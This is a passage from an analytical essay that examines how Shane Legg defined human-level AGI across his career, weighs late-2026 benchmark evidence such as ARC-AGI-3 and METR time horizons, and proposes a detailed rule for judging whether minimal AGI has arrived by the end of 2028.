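| 2025, interview with Fry | Minimal AGI | Do the cognitive things people can typically do | Disqualifies the machine |
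| 2025, interview with Fry | Full AGI | Cover the full range of human cognition, including its greatest achievements | Disqualifies the machine |

The thesis definition is a measure of intelligence, with no threshold for human level. It adds up how well an agent does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. No program can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score.

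Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 6 bits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/64. An agent that earns all the possible reward in the simpler environment and none in the other would score 0.125. An agent that earns 85% of the possible reward in both environments would score lower, at 0.120, even though it does well in the environment where the first agent fails completely.

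Legg's later definitions leave less room for this. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which Legg wrote with seven others, rates AI systems on performance and generality. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. For writing in English, for example, skilled adults are those fluent in English. The tasks include learning new skills but exclude physical work. The paper placed the chatbots of September 2023 one level lower, at "Emerging AGI".

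"Most" could mean 51% of tasks or 95%, so two people could apply the framework to the same system and disagree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticise the framework for recognising only narrow and general systems, and propose five levels of generality instead.

Legg explained his choice of threshold for minimal AGI in an interview with Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He said a lower threshold would include machines that fail at things we expect of people, while a much higher one would exclude many people we consider generally intelligent.

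### Is minimal AGI the target of 2009?

The case for treating them as the same target is that Legg's idea of AGI seems to have changed little. Morris and colleagues credit Legg and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with defining AGI as a machine that can do what people typically can, citing Legg's 2008 work. They say that Competent AGI probably fits this definition best. But Legg co-wrote the paper, so it partly reflects his later account of his own views. He told Fry that he had proposed the term as the name of a field of study, and that perhaps he should have defined it once people began asking when AGI would arrive.

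The case for an easier target rests on the consequences he expected. He told Despres that the risks of advanced AI would start to matter in practice once AI had passed human level. In 2025 he told Fry that a machine with typical human abilities "doesn't necessarily revolutionize the world", since a typical person isn't an Einstein or a Mozart. That sounds like a less demanding milestone than the one he described to Despres. But the two statements are compatible, because he had also told Despres that things would get crazy "at some point after" human-level AGI, possibly as late as 2040.

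Minimal AGI could also be the harder standard to meet. In June 2011 Legg assumed that a human-level machine would be "sub human" at some kinds of task, but minimal AGI can't be below typical human performance at any of them. A system with superhuman mathematics and a poor memory might have counted as roughly human level in 2011, but it wouldn't meet his definition today.

Most plausibly, Legg still has an ordinary person in mind but has become stricter about gaps in an AI's abilities. If so, judging his 2009 forecast by his 2025 definition holds it to a slightly stricter standard than he originally meant.

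### Legg's two-part test

Legg described to Fry how he would check for minimal AGI:

1. Testers collect a large set of cognitive tasks, perhaps thousands, for which they know how well people typically do.
2. The AI attempts all of them. If it fails at any, it isn't a minimal AGI.
3. If it passes, a team of people spends a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. They can look inside the system and do anything else they like to it.
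4. If they find such a task, the AI fails. If they still haven't found one after a few months, Legg would say that for most practical purposes it has arrived.

The second part, the hostile search, is the more original. It is much harder to prepare for than a fixed set of tasks, which developers can train a system to do. Legg rejected several popular tests because a machine could pass them and still lack something basic. One was to turn a sum of money into a million dollars, which he thought a trading program might do without being able to do anything else.

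However, no human would pass if the test were applied literally. A person with a 99% chance of success on each of 5,000 tasks will fail about 50 of them. The testers would have to compare success rates on each task instead of requiring a perfect record. The search has a similar problem, because a team that had two months with a willing volunteer could surely find odd failures in a person too. A failure should count against the machine only if most people succeed at the same task.

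Legg also didn't say what share of people must be able to do something before it counts as typical. Morris and colleagues had already pointed out that Legg's definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people it refers to.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Legg co-wrote, offers a partial answer. It divides human cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. It proposes testing an AI on all ten with secret tasks that an independent body has checked. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage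 of people the AI outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues don't say which profile would amount to AGI. They say that a system below the median in any faculty has a significant weakness, and that one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations. Few people would fit the second profile. If the ten scores were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but even if every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten.

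A system with a good profile could still fail Legg's test. Each faculty's score combines many tasks, so a system could be above the median for memory and still fail at one kind of remembering that everyone finds easy. The profile would work well as the first part of the test, followed by the hostile search to find failures that the profile doesn't show.

Nobody could have run even the first part when the paper came out in March 2026. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests of learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the good tests were public, so their answers might have been in AI systems' training data. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests.

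### What the systems of late 2026 can do

The best evidence that minimal AGI is close comes from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions. Players score higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. In the run with OpenAI's own features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. The human baseline is demanding because ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median of only those who finished it.

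The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

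ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness because, according to The Decoder, it wants to measure the intelligence of the model rather than that of the people who build software around it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, contains nothing specific to these games. OpenAI had already complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness held back its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's settings. People playing a game remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it seems odd to deny a machine that memory and then compare the two.

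Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, as long as people get the same tools, so 99.9% is probably the more relevant figure for Legg's test. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and is still a large improvement on the 7.8% that Sol scored with the same harness.

A few months earlier, failures would have been easy to find in games like these. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered that one action turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it had to turn the container before dipping it, and it scored 0% on that game. This is the kind of failure that would surprise us in a person, and Astra's score suggests that developers can remove such failures quickly.

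The other impressive number is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

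A model with a 16-hour horizon may still be unable to replace someone for two working days. If it has an even chance of completing each task, and the chances are independent, it will complete five in a row about 3% of the time. METR's tasks also come mostly from software and related fields, where a typical person would make no progress. The horizon is therefore good evidence of professional skill in those fields, but it is little evidence about gaps, which are the subject of Legg's test.

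Astra's reliability is one reason for doubt. TNW reports that its hallucination rate on a knowledge test by the research firm Artificial Analysis fell from 92% to 51%. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so in about half of those cases Astra gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. On OpenAI's own test the rate was 4.2%, but the company changed the published figure to 2% and then back, and two Stanford researchers complained that it hadn't disclosed the number of questions. Astra also did worse than Sol on some tests, including one on customer support for a bank.

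Knowing when to say "I don't know" is part of metacognition, and a team searching for failures would surely test that first, even though people also make things up and almost no one could answer some of Artificial Analysis's questions.

Legg thought the most important gap was learning over a long period. He told Fry that a new employee isn't expected to know everything on the first day but has to learn the job over time. AI models were bad at this, he said, because they become "relatively static objects" once training ends. He thought the solution might be to store recent experiences and gradually train them into the model. Astra learns the rules of a new game while it plays, and the adapter helps it retain them. ARC-AGI-3 and METR's horizon don't test whether a model can get much better at an unfamiliar job over a month.

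Legg's second example was reasoning about pictures. In December 2025 models could recognise two cars but had trouble telling which was bigger if one was further away, and they miscounted the lines meeting at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing either problem. ARC-AGI-3 uses abstract games, so Astra's success on it doesn't show that it can judge perspective in a photograph.

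Speed could be another gap. The survey by Luo and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores fell sharply when games kept running while it was thinking. Ordinary people play such games without difficulty. Burnell and colleagues treat speed separately from the ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware, but they want testers to measure it.

Astra would therefore probably fail Legg's test, most likely on long-term learning. A developer would have to show that its system can learn a job before anyone could reasonably claim that it passes. However, the list of known failures is much shorter than in 2025, and Legg said from the start that he expected it to shrink over several years.

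### Who says AGI has arrived

OpenAI made the boldest claim. According to TNW, it declared the "AGI era" because Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. That score doesn't show that Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI. As Morris and colleagues note, the company's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and playing ARC-AGI-3 is not such work.

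Others have made the same claim with less evidence. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models were already AGIs because they could discuss so many topics and attempt so many tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a system must also do the tasks reliably. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, more than a fifth of the researchers said AGI existed.

ARC Prize, which built the test, disagrees with OpenAI. It says of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was lacking. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize warned that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which the real world often lacks. But in OpenAI's launch post, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called Astra "a meaningful step change". ARC Prize also admits that it had expected people to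 keep needing fewer actions than AI, and that they no longer do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, also disputed in September 2026 that Astra is AGI, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. His definition requires flexibility, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's. According to *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), he wants a single system to succeed at three or more of five tasks:

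- understanding a film
- understanding a novel
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen
- writing a 10,000-line program without bugs
- turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols

Morris and colleagues doubt that passing Marcus's tasks would be enough for AGI. Legg would presumably agree, since a system could complete three of the five tasks and still be unable to learn a card game.

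Some researchers prefer to give a percentage. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) puts GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to the abilities of a well-educated adult. A percentage is useful for tracking progress, but like the formula in Legg's thesis, it can give a high total even when a system fails at something important.

Legg himself is among those who say AGI hasn't arrived, or was in September, when he called such claims premature.

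### Legg's prediction about sceptics

Legg expected that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny it. But people would also deny it if it had not arrived, so today's denials are not a sign that he was right.

Suppose sceptics are certain to deny that AGI has arrived if it hasn't, and 95% likely to deny it if it has. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that AGI had arrived should then lower that to 49% on hearing a denial. Announcements that AGI has arrived aren't much better as evidence, since some people made them in 2023 and companies have a financial interest in making them.

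Anyone can check a sceptic's objection if he names something that most people can do and the machine can't. No test result could confirm or refute Al Fin's 2009 objection that human intelligence isn't algorithmic, because it concerns how the brain works. But he allowed that a machine might reach human level by some other route, so he could in principle have accepted a test of what machines can do.

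The prediction can't come true until AGI arrives, so by Legg's own account it is too early to judge it. When AGI arrives, at least one stubborn sceptic will surely deny it, which makes the prediction almost impossible to get wrong. Legg's supporters could also get into the habit of dismissing sound objections as the denial he told them to expect.

Legg made a somewhat different prediction in the Fry interview, guessing that in some years AI systems would be so capable in so many ways that people would call them AGI and argue about it less. Both predictions could be right if the denials come first and then fade. But common usage would be a poor test of his forecast, since people might start calling systems AGI while they still had obvious gaps.

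### A rule for 31 December 2028

Believers and sceptics would do better to agree on a rule before the deadline. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* records a loose precedent, in which Marcus challenged Elon Musk to a $100,000 bet after Musk predicted AGI by 2029. Nobody can settle such a bet without agreed terms. The following rule combines Legg's test with the methods of Burnell and colleagues. Its numbers are suggestions that neither Legg nor his critics have agreed to.

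Minimal AGI has arrived by 31 December 2028 if one AI system meets these conditions:

1. **The system.** Its developer finished this version by the deadline and doesn't change it during the test, except that the system may learn for itself. It can use any memory, tools and harness that the developer provides for general use. It doesn't have to be on sale.
2. **The comparison.** A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education attempts the same tasks, with the same instructions, tools and time limits. A task counts as typical if at least three quarters of them succeed.
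3. **The tasks.** An independent body prepares thousands of secret, non-physical tasks that cover all ten faculties. Several of them last a month and require the system to learn an unfamiliar office job.
4. **The pass mark.** On every typical task, the system succeeds about as often as the people do. Testers repeat an apparent failure with new versions of the task before they count it.
5. **The search.** A team then has two months and full access to the system to find a typical task that it fails. Sceptics choose half the team. Any failure has to hold up on new versions of the task, and with a new sample of people.

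Each side appoints a judge, and those two choose a third. Testing may continue until the end of 2029. If nobody has run the whole test by then, the judges decide from the published evidence, and anyone who claims that AGI arrived has to prove it.

Believers should be able to accept this test because it doesn't require a robot body, a work of genius or any effect on the economy, and it doesn't count strange failures that people share. Sceptics help run the search for failures, and a single confirmed failure decides the test in their favour. Marcus might object that the test leaves out cooking, but a system could pass his own test without being able to cook.

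| Borderline case at the end of 2028 | Has minimal AGI arrived? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A system masters every new game but can't learn an office job in a month | No | It fails a typical task |
| A system proves famous conjectures but miscounts the lines in a simple diagram | No | Brilliance elsewhere doesn't make up for a failure |
| A system learns the job by keeping good notes, and its trained connections never change | Yes, if it passes the rest | Only the result counts |
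| A system passes only with software that its developer wrote for these tasks | No | The harness isn't for general use |
| A system needs six hours for something people do in ten minutes | No | People and machines have the same time limit |
| A system passes everything but can't control a robot in a kitchen | Yes | Physical tasks don't count |
| A company keeps a successful system secret until March 2029, then submits it | Yes, if the judges confirm when the company finished it | The system doesn't have to be on sale |
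| A system fails in 2028, and an improved version passes in 2029 | No | The developer finished the successful version too late |
| Most people call a system AGI, but the search team confirms a failure | No | Popular usage doesn't count |

The hardest case is a system that passes all but a handful of several thousand tasks. Under the rule it isn't a minimal AGI, which is correct by Legg's current definition. But it might well be "roughly human level" as he meant it in 2009, when he had set no such condition. The testers should publish the share of typical tasks the system passed along with the verdict, so that anyone judging the 2009 forecast can tell a near miss from a clear failure.
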